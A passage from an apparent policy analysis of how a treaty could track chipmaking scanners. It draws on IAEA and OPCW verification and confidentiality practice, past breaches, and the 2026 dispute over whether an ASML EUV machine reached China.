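The same method could work for scanners in Europe, where the Commission could collect reports from fabs in Ireland, Germany and elsewhere. Extending it to the main rivals, the United States and China, would be much harder because they share no institutions with power over their companies. Euratom's members had already agreed to give common institutions that power.

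### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared reactor fuel in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, with plants at sites Iraq had never declared and laboratories at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings inspectors had been visiting.

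Iraq's accounts for its declared nuclear fuel had balanced, but its secret plants were outside every material balance area, so more careful bookkeeping at the declared sites would not have exposed them. The balanced accounts did not rule out misuse of the declared fuel either. In 1995, Iraq admitted that after invading Kuwait in 1990 it had started a crash programme to make a bomb from that fuel. The Gulf War interrupted the programme.

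North Korea gave a false account of a plant that it had declared. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and its initial report said that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant in Yongbyon. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, and reprocessing removes the americium already present. The ratio of the two therefore gives a rough date for the separation:

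$$t \approx \frac{14.3}{\ln 2} \ln\left(1 + \frac{Am}{Pu}\right)$$

Here t is the time in years, and Am and Pu are the numbers of americium-241 and plutonium-241 atoms. A ratio of 0.1 means that the plutonium was separated about two years earlier. The samples pointed to several operations over several years, and the plutonium did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from it. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared, but could not tell how much more.

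In February 1993, the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two North Korean sites that it suspected of holding undeclared waste. INFCIRC/153 lets the agency's Board of Governors call for urgent action without waiting for a dispute to end. North Korea had no veto, unlike the United States and China under the MIRI draft, but it refused to open the sites and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. The Board then referred the case to the Security Council.

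The state's accounts failed in both countries, but different evidence exposed the failures. In North Korea, inspectors could check the state's account against physical traces at a declared plant, while in Iraq they first needed to know where to look. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it report more of their nuclear industry and open more places to inspectors. IAEA guidance now lists the search for undeclared material and activities as a separate objective, which needs more varied information and wider access than checking declared stocks.

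Inspectors cannot use radioactive decay to date a scanner's past use. Scanners keep logs, and some of their parts wear with use, but owners can edit logs and replace parts. An inspector who suspected that a declared scanner had secretly run at night would have weaker physical evidence than the inspectors at Yongbyon had. It would be easier to establish that the scanner was there than to establish when it had run.

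### A scanner moves between two fabs

For example, a country might have two fabs, each its own balance area, with ten scanners at fab A and six at fab B. On 12 May their owner moves one machine, number 4417, from A to B. Both fabs record the move in their ledgers and report it to the national authority. The authority checks that the serial numbers agree and sends both reports to the treaty's secretariat by 30 June. The books now show nine machines at A and seven at B, and inspectors count the same numbers at the next inspection.

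Now suppose that the government wants a scanner for a secret fab that appears in no declaration. It has several ways to falsify the record:

| The government's story | Books at A and B | Machines at A and B | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4417 is still at A | 10 and 6 | 9 and 6 | A count at A |
| 4417 has moved to B | 9 and 7 | 9 and 6 | A count at B |
| A has scrapped 4417 | 9 and 6 | 9 and 6 | A rule that inspectors must witness scrapping |
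| 4417 never appeared in the initial report | 9 and 6 | 9 and 6 | A delivery record from outside the country |

No comparison of documents would expose the invented transfer to B, because both reports come through the same government office, which can make every detail agree. Only a visit to B would show that the machine is missing. The government might borrow a scanner from A for the visit, but machines this large take a long time to dismantle, move and install, and inspectors would detect the substitution if they counted the machines at both fabs on the same day. A better deception would be to put the number 4417 on an undeclared scanner and show them that. To catch it, inspectors would have to check the machine's major parts as well as its number plate.

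The accounts would still balance if a state falsely reported scrapping a machine, so the registry would need a rule about who may remove a machine from the list. Under INFCIRC/153, a state cannot end safeguards on nuclear material by declaring that it has used the material up. The IAEA has to determine that the material is consumed, diluted beyond use or practicably irrecoverable. Before a scanner is removed from the list, an inspector could watch the owner destroy the lens and other parts that are hard to replace.

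Leaving scanner 4417 out of the declaration would repeat Iraq's method, and no later balance would show it missing. If the scanner was imported, however, the exporting country would know that it had delivered one more machine than the importer declared. Nuclear suppliers already keep such records. The IAEA handbook describes bilateral agreements that require the buyer to track supplied material or equipment and report on it to the seller's government. The Netherlands could ask for the same when it licenses a scanner for export, which would give the secretariat a list to compare with the buyer's declaration.

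A scanner made and used in the same country would leave no such foreign record. If Aishengna delivered a machine to a Chinese fab, the Chinese government would oversee the maker, the buyer and the office that reports to the secretariat. It could leave the machine out of all three sets of records, and the secretariat would then have to learn of it from an inspection of Aishengna's factory, from another country's intelligence or from someone who worked at the factory.

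## An international secretariat: the chemical weapons model

Most fabs are private businesses, and their owners worry about competitors as well as foreign governments. The closest precedent for an international office that collects data from private industry is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. It carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Chemical plants, like fabs, are hard to police because the same equipment can have lawful and unlawful uses. Equipment that makes pesticides can also make ingredients for nerve gas, so the OPCW has to check many lawful businesses to find an unlawful one.

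### From a chemical company to The Hague

The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. It also covers larger plants that make other organic chemicals. A company whose output passes a set threshold reports to its national authority. In Britain this authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. An Indian legal text published by Indian Kanoon lists such an authority's tasks, including collecting data, checking that declarations are accurate and complete, coordinating inspections and protecting confidential information.

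Each year, states must send declarations through their national authorities to the OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat. They report what their plants did in the past year and, for chemicals on the three lists, what they expect the plants to do in the next. China declares its chemical plants in the same way. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) records how far states had met the requirement by 31 March.

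Companies do not always have to give exact figures. A plant that makes only unlisted organic chemicals reports its output as a range: under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or over 10,000 tonnes. Fabs could report running time to a scanner registry in the same way. If a fab reported only that a machine ran for more than half of the month, inspectors would know that the machine was in use, but a rival would not learn exactly how busy it was.

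Inspectors then visit some of the sites. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) counts 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025:

| Type of site | What it handles | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents and their close ingredients, in small amounts for permitted uses such as research | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals that could serve in weapons and have limited commercial use | 49 |
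| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that could serve in weapons but that industry makes in bulk | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | Organic chemicals on none of the lists | 130 |

The OPCW plans 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, although the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, warned that travel costs and poor security might keep it from completing the 2026 programme. Roughly 5,000 declared industrial sites have been open to inspection in recent years. At 200 visits a year, inspectors would reach the average site once every 25 years. They visit sites with the most dangerous chemicals far more often, which leaves fewer visits for the rest.

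A scanner registry would cover far fewer sites. If it included 150 fabs, an inspectorate of the OPCW's size could visit each one at least once a year and count every machine.

Late payments could still disrupt a secretariat's work. In October 2025 late payments by member states, including major contributors, forced the OPCW's secretariat to use up its reserve, according to the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). Even when full, the reserve pays for only about five weeks of work. The United States and China would probably be the largest contributors to a scanner secretariat, so either could weaken it by paying late.

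### What the secretariat cannot find out alone

Only the national authority may officially give the secretariat a country's information, so a company cannot correct a false declaration by writing to The Hague itself. Some companies may not have a legal duty to declare, since the OPCW counts 62 member states, almost a third, that have only partly written the convention into national law or have not done so at all. Such gaps in national law would matter less for scanners, because few countries have advanced fabs and most of those have strong export-control offices.

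Syria shows how hard it can be for a secretariat to establish what a government is hiding. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a stock of chemical weapons, which the OPCW verified had been destroyed. The secretariat repeatedly reported that the declaration was incomplete, but it could not establish the full extent of the programme. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, inspectors gained much better access and confirmed that officials had deliberately left out important parts. By March 2026, the secretariat had settled only seven of 26 open questions about Syria's declarations, and the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme.

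The Syrian case adds to the lesson of Iraq's secret enrichment plants by showing that a secretariat can discover that a declaration is false and still be unable, a decade later, to replace it with an accurate one. For imported scanners, the exporting country's delivery records would help the secretariat work out what the declaration should have said.

A treaty also has to let inspectors visit everything that states must declare. OPCW members declare the riot control agents, such as tear gas, that they hold for police use, but do not have to accept regular inspections of those stocks. The secretariat therefore cannot verify that the chemicals stay with the police. If a scanner treaty listed both DUV and EUV machines but allowed inspections of only the EUV ones, the secretariat would have to trust what states declared about their DUV machines.

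The convention has a stronger procedure for suspected cheating than the MIRI draft does. Any member state, but not the secretariat, can request a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. But no state requested one in the convention's first quarter-century, perhaps because an accuser would have to reveal intelligence and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

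### The Confidentiality Annex

The convention's rules on secrecy are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex. The member states have also adopted a detailed policy for applying it, and OPCW (2017) sets out the revised version. Together they govern how information is handled from the moment a state hands it over.

The secretariat may ask only for the minimum it needs. What it receives is confidential if the state concerned says so, or if the Director-General judges that disclosure could harm that state or the working of the convention. The state then chooses one of three levels:

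| Level | Harm if it leaked | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the convention | Routine confidential letters, general reports on verification |
| OPCW Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports and plans, unpublished details of production |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples, site plans, lists of customers and the quantities sold to them |

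A declaration can fall under any of the three levels, depending on how sensitive the state considers it. The OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) advises national officials to consider the damage a leak could do and the advantage it could give others, such as a competing firm. The secretariat cannot lower the level without the state's written consent, and the protection lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a time limit.

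The levels govern how readers must handle a document, not who may read it. Under the Annex, the secretariat routinely gives every member the other members' initial and annual declarations, so that each can be confident the others are complying. A state cannot prevent this by marking its declaration Highly Protected. If a scanner treaty copied this rule, the United States would have access to a Chinese declaration that listed machines by fab, as it would under the MIRI draft, and so would every other member.

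Governments that receive confidential data must protect it about as well as comparable secrets of their own and use it only for the convention's purposes. On request, they must explain how they handle the data and name the people who have received it. These rules might deter an official from giving a declaration to a local chemical company, but they would do little to stop an intelligence analyst from remembering how many lithography scanners a rival had declared.

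Details from inspections reach fewer people. An inspection report must contain only facts relevant to compliance, and the secretariat can remove sensitive details before sending it to other states. Inspectors are not allowed to record unrelated secrets they happen to see.

Each secretariat employee's job description specifies what confidential data they may see, and rank alone gives nobody a right to it. The secretariat must tell a state at least 30 days before an employee gets access to confidential information about activities on its territory. It logs each access. Copying a Highly Protected document requires either a standing order or the recorded consent of another senior official. Files on particular plants use codes instead of names as far as effective verification allows.

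Employees sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The Annex also forbids them to disclose confidential information after they leave, with no time limit. A scanner registry's secrecy agreements should last at least as long as the machines.

If a state alleges a leak, or there are sufficient signs of one, the Director-General must investigate. An employee under suspicion may lose access or be suspended during the investigation. If it takes more than three months, the Director-General reports on progress to those concerned. Employees who broke the rules face disciplinary measures, and former employees can lose financial entitlements. International officials normally have immunity from national courts, but the Director-General may waive it after a serious breach so that a country can prosecute.

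These penalties fall mainly on individuals. The Annex frees the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff, so a company whose secrets leaked could not recover its losses from the organisation. When a government appears to be responsible, the Director-General can ask it for an explanation and can raise the matter with the Executive Council. But the government's duty to help the investigation applies only "to the extent possible".

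The Confidentiality Commission handles disputes between a state and the OPCW over a breach of confidentiality. Its 20 members, four from each of five world regions, serve in a personal capacity. They first try to mediate, and if that fails, they write a report with non-binding recommendations. Two states in dispute can agree in advance to accept a binding decision. The Commission also practises on invented disputes, and the OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024) announced an exercise in conciliation and arbitration.

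The procedure would probably handle a careless employee or a minor commercial leak reasonably well. It would be much less useful if one great power accused another of stealing the whole scanner registry. The accused government could withhold its evidence and ignore the recommendations, and the stolen data would remain useful to it.

### How the IAEA's rules differ

The IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, is stricter about what other states may read. The agency may share specific information it obtains through safeguards only with its Board of Governors, which represents 35 states, and with employees who need it for their work, and only as much as the agency needs to share to do its job. It may also publish summaries of the material under safeguards if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

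| | OPCW | IAEA | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read a state's declaration | All member states | Agency staff who need it, with limited details for the Board | The Coalition Technical Body, the United States and China |
| Can the state keep some details at the site? | Yes, if inspectors need them only there | Yes, for especially sensitive design information | No provision for fabs |

The IAEA's approach would suit a fab owner better, because a rival government would not automatically receive the entries. But the rival would have to trust the agency's conclusion. Under the OPCW's rules, American analysts could compare a Chinese declaration with their own intelligence and perhaps notice a missing fab. They could still send the agency a tip under the IAEA's rules, but they could not check it against the declaration themselves.

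The Board is also a weak point for confidentiality. When the IAEA investigates a country, its reports to the Board can be detailed. For years, its restricted reports on Iran, which include figures for enriched uranium, have regularly reached journalists soon after member governments received them. A scanner secretariat that reported a suspicious fab to a similar board should expect the details to become public.

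### Known breaches

In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its computer network. The OPCW had just confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent used against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. The Netherlands expelled the officers and, in October, disclosed the operation. Russia denied that they had been attacking the organisation. The case shows that a state was willing to send a team to the building, but not that anyone has stolen the OPCW's industry data, because the officers failed and there is no public proof of which files they wanted. The host country's intelligence service stopped them, so a scanner secretariat would need a host able and willing to protect it.

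Attacks on the OPCW have continued. In March 2026 it reported blocking more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since the Council's previous session, in October. Most were probably ordinary spam and fraud. The OPCW also blocked a more worrying advanced campaign, of a kind that could have given the attackers control of its systems or access to confidential information. The reported figures cover only blocked attacks, so others may have gone undetected.

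In 2012, hackers published contact details of nuclear experts, and the IAEA confirmed that the details came from an old server it had already shut down. This was embarrassing, but much less serious than a theft of safeguards data would have been.

In a more serious case, the IAEA reported in May 2025 that its investigation of Iran had found conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in 2022 that Iranian officials used such documents, from the 2000s, to prepare for inspectors' questions. How Iran got them is not publicly known. The IAEA was in dispute with Iran when it reported the finding, though the finding fits the newspaper's account.

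For a scanner registry, this case matters more than the stolen contact list. A government already knows where its own machines are, so it would gain little by stealing its own entries. It would gain much more from the secretariat's private notes on which machines the inspectors had doubts about and which fab they planned to visit next. The OPCW lists its inspection plans as an example of information at the middle level of secrecy, but a scanner secretariat should put its own plans at the highest level.

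Governments can also use inspections as cover for espionage. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used the United Nations Special Commission, which was disarming Iraq, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The commission relied heavily on experts and equipment lent by governments. A scanner secretariat could reduce this risk by employing its own inspectors and owning their instruments, although some staff might still spy for their home countries.

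### Iran's accusations in 2025

Iran has accused the IAEA of a much worse breach. In June 2025, shortly before Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, Iranian state media claimed that captured Israeli documents showed the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. Iranian officials also accused the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, of working with Israel, an accusation he rejected. Iran has not published evidence that would let outsiders confirm the claims.

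The killings do not prove the accusation, because Israel had other sources, including a large part of Iran's nuclear archive, which its agents removed from a warehouse in Tehran in 2018. But the IAEA cannot easily prove that no employee ever passed on a name. The accusation remains unproven and may never be settled publicly.

The consequences of the alleged leak are better established. In early July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law, and the agency withdrew its remaining inspectors. The attacks and a critical resolution by the Board were also among Iran's reasons. But a state that wants to expel inspectors will find an accusation of spying useful whether or not it is true. A log of everyone who opened a file, like the one the OPCW keeps, would help a secretariat defend itself. It could show that an accused employee had never opened the relevant records, but not what an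 authorised reader did with them afterwards.

### What a thief could do with a scanner database

A central database would be more valuable than the separate declarations in it. The OPCW recognises in its policy that combined information can be more sensitive than any single piece. A rival can estimate a fab's output from its entry, but the whole database would show how a country divides its production between older and newer chips and which plants are expanding.

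A military planner could use the database to find where a country's capacity is concentrated. Suppose a country has 200 scanners in 20 fabs, and five of the fabs hold 120 of them. A planner who knew only the addresses and picked five at random would hit 50 scanners on average, or 25% of the total. With the database, the planner could pick the five that hold 60%. The real advantage would be smaller, because large fabs are visible from space and companies announce many of their investments. But the database would still help distinguish a fab full of advanced scanners from an equally large one with older machines. An attack would also do lasting damage, because scanners are difficult to replace.

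Replacing the names of fabs with codes, as the OPCW does for chemical plants, would offer limited protection because there are only a few dozen advanced fabs, compared with thousands of chemical plants. If the registry listed 40 new immersion scanners under one code, an analyst could probably guess the owner from public news.

An intruder who could change the database might do more harm than one who could only read it. Deleting a serial number would help hide a machine, and adding a false one could start a dispute over a machine that never existed. The secretariat should therefore keep offline copies and regularly compare them with the working database.

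### Leaving the records in the owner's country

The Confidentiality Annex allows some records to stay in the inspected state. Photographs, plans and other papers that inspectors need only at one site can stay there under lock and key, and the state's national authority may hold some other data. INFCIRC/153 similarly lets the IAEA examine a nuclear plant's design information on the state's premises if the state considers it particularly sensitive, provided that the information remains available for later visits.

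A fab could keep its scanners' service records and hours of use in a sealed cabinet or on a computer with no network connection. Inspectors would read these records on site and report only whether they matched the declaration. The secretariat would then have no such records to steal, and a break-in at one fab would expose only that fab's records.

This would protect the figures that change from week to week, but not the number and model of the machines. An outsider who knew those could still estimate the fab's output to within a factor of about two, assuming the machines printed at least half the time.

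The sites could stay out of the central database as well. The secretariat would then hold a list of serial numbers and models for each country, while the national authority kept the list of their locations. Inspectors could choose a serial number and require the authority to show them the machine within a day, too short a time to move one from a secret fab. At any fab they visited, they could also compare every machine with the country's list, and any scanner missing from it would be undeclared. They would need the right to choose which fabs to visit, or the authority could steer them away from the ones with extra machines. Over several years the inspectors would learn most of the locations anyway, but a thief could no longer copy them all at once from the central database.

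Local storage makes records harder to compare. If two fabs in different countries listed the same lens as part of two different scanners, a central computer could find the duplicate immediately, but two teams each reading one fab's records might never notice it. The central list should therefore include the serial numbers of major parts, which would reveal little about output.

The owner could also alter a local record between visits. Seals on the cabinet would show that somebody had opened it, and the secretariat could detect changes by holding an encrypted record or a mathematical fingerprint of the contents. Neither safeguard would recover a file that the owner had destroyed.

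A recent case in Syria shows the risk. In August 2025 the OPCW secretariat learned of 75 undeclared cylinders, possibly chemical weapons, at a military base near Aleppo. It asked the new authorities to leave them in place until inspectors could travel there safely. When the inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them in December and that they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard, where inspectors found parts that may have come from them. The removal may have been a blunder, since the new government was cooperating with the OPCW and opened an investigation, but the inspectors could no longer examine the cylinders intact.

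Local records are also the first thing a treaty body would lose if a government stopped cooperating. In January 2026, Syria's new authorities gave the OPCW 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents. The secretariat had been asking questions about the country's programme for over a decade, but it received the boxes only after the government changed.

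## ASML's own records and the 2026 dispute over a missing machine

A manufacturer that services its own machines has records that do not pass through the government of the country where the machines are. In 2026 ASML had to defend itself with such records after American officials told it that one of its EUV machines might be in China. The dispute is the closest thing so far to a test of a manufacturer as record-keeper, though it involved no inspectors or agreed rules.

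### The accusation and the answer

ASML has never had permission to send an EUV machine to China. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked the first sale at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, told ASML's senior leaders in a series of meetings, including one in April 2026, that a machine might have reached China anyway. Bloomberg made the talks public in June, citing unnamed people who knew about them. Hindustan Times also ran the report, under the title *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned China may have top*.

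By then ASML had been circulating a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". The company counted 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 it listed as decommissioned, with none in China. It wrote that it automatically detects "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity" in the machines. It added that customers cannot move one without ASML's help, because the machines need special handling.

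Senior American officials, also unnamed, then told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped China special equipment for transporting EUV machines, as well as components that could go into one. They would not show the evidence, which they called too sensitive, or say whether they had seen any sign of a complete machine in China. ASML denied the allegations and said it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine".

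Both statements about components could be true, because a part that fits both DUV and EUV machines "could be used" in an EUV machine without being specially designed for one. The claim about transport equipment is harder to reconcile with ASML's denial. ASML rejected that claim too, but its wording, read narrowly, covers things used in a machine and not a frame for lifting one. Neither kind of shipment would prove that a whole machine had arrived. Loose parts would be at least as useful to the Chinese engineers who have reportedly built their own EUV prototype.

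The Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that any investigation would be a matter for Dutch customs and that the government had taken no action over the American claims. Gore-Langton (2026) points out in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* that the United States had previously voiced suspicions about EUV machines in China without producing evidence.

The American government appears to have published nothing about this since June. Officials may have good reasons to protect a source, but they also declined to tell Bloomberg why, if they had such evidence, they had not punished ASML or tightened the restrictions on it. Based on the public record, it looks unlikely that China has a complete EUV machine, and the claim about parts is unresolved.

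### Why the count did not settle it

ASML was trying to prove a negative, and its figures could do only part of the work. If B is the number of EUV machines it has ever delivered, then

$$B = U + R + X$$

where U is the number in use, R the number retired and X everything else, such as machines in transit, in storage or missing. ASML's document gives U as 314 and R as 26, which add up to 340. To show that X contains no missing machine, the company would also have to prove B. Outsiders can add up the yearly sales in its annual reports, but this is a rough check, since a company may record a sale some time after it ships the machine. A list of serial numbers from the first machine onwards would be a better one.

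Inspectors would then have to visit all 314 machines, because a random check of 30 would have less than a 10% chance of including a single missing one. That is feasible for a treaty secretariat because a few large chipmakers own most of the machines. ASML would have little authority to invite American officials into its customers' fabs.

The 26 retired machines, nearly 8% of the total, deserve more attention than they received, because a decommissioned machine might be scrap, a source of spare parts or a complete scanner in crates. As with nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, the registry should not remove a machine on the owner's word alone.

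### How a manufacturer keeps track of its machines

ASML's confidence comes from four kinds of vendor-held data, which fail in different ways.

| Record | What the manufacturer learns | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sales file | Model, serial number, buyer and delivery address | The buyer resells or moves the machine |
| Remote diagnostics | Whether a connected machine is running and what is wrong with it | The owner disconnects it |
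| Spare-part orders | Which machine needs a part, and roughly how hard it works | The owner buys parts elsewhere or strips another machine |
| Field engineers' reports | That the machine was at the site on a certain day | The owner stops admitting the engineers |

Of the four, only the sales file needs no cooperation from the owner after delivery, but it also goes out of date the fastest.

Remote diagnostics depend on telemetry, the status data a machine automatically sends over a network. Telemetry gives the fastest warning, since a scanner has to be switched off before anyone can take it apart. But a signal can be lost for many innocent reasons, such as a power cut, a network fault or planned maintenance. If each of the 314 EUV machines dropped its connection twice a year, ASML would have 628 alerts to explain, or about 12 a week. ASML could manage that because its own employees constantly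 look after the machines, so somebody on site can check.

A working connection is also weaker evidence of location than it seems, because it shows only that something is sending the data a certain scanner would send. A government with good engineers might replay old data from another computer while moving the scanner to a secret fab. It would be much harder to deceive an engineer who came to replace a part. Telemetry and visits therefore work best together, with the signal covering the time between visits.

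The size of EUV machines also makes them hard to steal unnoticed. Tom's Hardware reports that a machine weighs 180 tons, has 100,000 components and travels in pieces on several aircraft. It considers it impossible to intercept such a shipment quietly or build a scanner from scrap. That goes too far, since a government might manage it if it were willing to spend heavily and wait for years. Even so, a stolen EUV machine would need specialists to reassemble it, a steady supply of parts and a replacement for ASML's daily support. A thief would be unlikely to arrange all of that without leaving a trace in ASML's records.

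### DUV scanners and machines from other makers

ASML's document was about EUV machines only. A registry would have more trouble with DUV scanners, which their owners can run with less help. Fedasiuk and Torres wrote for the American Enterprise Institute that ASML often carries out the six-monthly maintenance of China's immersion machines at the fab. If a machine with no remote connection were moved between visits, ASML might not notice until the next one, which would be about three months later on average and almost six if the machine left the day after a visit.

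Outsiders have to estimate how many DUV machines China has. IO+ puts the number in operation at more than 300. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, from December 2026, repeats an estimate of at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023. These figures probably cover only immersion scanners, because Fedasiuk and Torres's data imply that Chinese buyers took about 260 DUV machines of all kinds in 2024 alone. If the totals included every kind, very few machines would be left for all the other years.

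Spending figures roughly support the higher estimate. According to IO+, Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. Fedasiuk and Torres value about 90 immersion scanners at $5–7 billion, or $56–78 million each. At those prices, $13 billion would buy between 167 and 234 machines, and the estimate of 340 implies that China added at least 170. The two sources may share some data, so their agreement is not strong evidence. ASML could look up the number of machines sold in its own sales records.

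The sales file would not show where each machine is now. Dutch licences offer a second source for recent exports, but the Netherlands began controlling exports of advanced DUV machines only in September 2023. For earlier exports, a treaty body would depend mainly on ASML's records and whatever customs offices had kept.

Resale weakens the records further. If the new owner asks ASML to install or upgrade the scanner, ASML learns where it is. If the owner uses third-party engineers and grey-market parts, as some Chinese fabs do, ASML knows only where the machine was at its last service visit. A registrar should therefore record the date someone last saw each machine, because an entry that ASML confirmed last month is much better evidence than one that nobody has confirmed since 2019.

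A registry built on ASML's records would omit machines from other makers. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that SMIC's 7 nm production lines use a Nikon immersion scanner, the NSR-S631E, as well as ASML machines. The registry would also need Nikon's and Canon's sales and service files, and the Japanese government would have to agree. Neither company's telemetry has had a public test like ASML's in June. Many of their older machines probably belong to second or third owners, which makes the files less complete.

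ASML's records also don't cover Chinese-built scanners. SMEE's best-known model, the SSA/800-10W, has not been confirmed in production use, according to Tom's Hardware. Aishengna's immersion scanner could matter more. If the company makes the 25 or so machines it reportedly plans for 2026 and 2027, and the estimate of 340 foreign ones is right, ASML and Nikon would have no records of roughly 7% of China's immersion scanners. That share would rise with each further year of Chinese production. Aishengna's own records would not provide an independent check, because the company is state-owned.

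### Why ASML might not be a neutral record-keeper

ASML earns a large part of its income from the country whose machines it would report on. China's share of its sales has moved a great deal in a few years:

| Period | China's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 15% | Equipment sales |
| 2024 | 40% | Equipment sales |
| 2025 | 29.1% | Net sales |
| First nine months of 2026 | 19% | Revenue |

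The 2025 figure comes from Zhang (2026), *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, and the others come from the December Hindustan Times article. The rows are not strictly comparable because equipment sales leave out service work, but the fall is clear. Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China* reports that China's share of system sales dropped from 36% to 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and attributes this to stricter controls.

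A company in this position has a reason not to look too hard for a machine that a Chinese customer has moved, because reporting the customer could lose it the next order. It also has a reason not to find its own mistakes, because a missing scanner might lead to a prosecution or a tighter export ban. The American officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that ASML put short-term profit above national security, and they cited its rush to ship DUV machines before Dutch controls took effect. Those shipments were legal. They show that ASML will ship before a deadline when the rules allow it, as most companies would, but not that it would falsify a record.

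China would worry about the opposite. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that anything ASML's engineers saw in a fab would end up in Washington, because ASML has to obey Dutch export law and needs the goodwill of the United States, where important parts of its machines come from.

In November 2025 a new Dutch book about ASML appeared to give that suspicion some support. ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) called any reference to an offer "to any government to act on their behalf" factually incorrect and significantly misleading. It also denied that the company had ever knowingly broken an agreement with the Dutch, American or any other government. The denial is unambiguous, and nobody has publicly confirmed that ASML offered Washington information about Chinese customers. But the suspicion alone would harm a registry, because China could refuse ASML as custodian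 without proof, just as Iran turned against the IAEA without needing proof.

ASML's customers have their own secrets. Telemetry shows when a machine runs, when it stops and what goes wrong, and hours of use are among the most revealing facts about a fab. Engineers who calibrate a scanner or adjust a process may also see how a customer prints its hardest layers. These customers compete with one another, but they tolerate this access because it keeps their machines running and they trust ASML not to pass on what it learns. If ASML had to forward everything to a treaty body, some would probably disconnect their machines from its telemetry.

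Negotiators could avoid most of this by asking ASML to report each month only the serial number of each scanner, its site and the date of ASML's last confirmed contact with it. ASML would keep the fault logs and hours of use to itself. Inspectors who found a discrepancy could ask the owner, not ASML, for more.

The files would still attract thieves. Gore-Langton recalls a 2018 American court ruling that a competitor set up by former ASML employees had stolen the company's secrets. That case concerned technology, not customers' data, but it shows how much a few insiders can take.

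### Which governments could reach the records

ASML's main files fall under Dutch law. Sjoerdsma said in June that customs can investigate the company and that the public prosecutor takes over if there is evidence of a crime. The Dutch state could therefore probably obtain ASML's service records in a criminal case. A treaty on mutual help in criminal cases could then require the Netherlands to give records to American prosecutors who asked for them. But the Netherlands has no standing duty to share the records with the United States or China, and a registry would need one.

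The United States has less direct power over the files but a good deal over the machines. American law already applies to some foreign products that contain American technology, and Fedasiuk and Torres note that Cymer, in California, makes light sources for ASML's scanners. A bill now before Congress would cover nearly all modern scanners, because it would extend the law to foreign equipment with any American content or with chips presumably designed or made with American technology.

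IO+ reports that under Chinese decrees from 2026, a foreign company could face severe punishment if it broke a contract in order to obey another country's sanctions. Chinese limits on sending data abroad could also keep telemetry from leaving the country. ASML might then face an American order to stop servicing a machine, a Chinese order to continue and a treaty duty to report on it either way.

### How a servicing ban could blind the manufacturer

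Dutch and Japanese companies may still maintain equipment in Chinese fabs, even equipment they could no longer sell there, but American toolmakers may not, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. In April 2024, *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* (Lim, 2024) described plans to send an American delegation to the Netherlands to press for a halt to such servicing. According to Bloomberg, neither the Biden administration nor its successor had secured one by June 2026.

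By then Congress had taken up the matter. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, was introduced in the House on 2 April, and senators introduced a companion bill that also seeks licence rules for servicing from allies. Under the House text, the United States would first ask its allies to match its controls. If they did not, it would impose its own rules on their companies. Later that month, the bill's sponsor offered a softer version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Fedasiuk and Torres proposed a servicing ban that would instead depend on what a machine can do.

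| Proposal | Machines affected | Rule for servicing | Time for allies to act |
|---|---|---|---|
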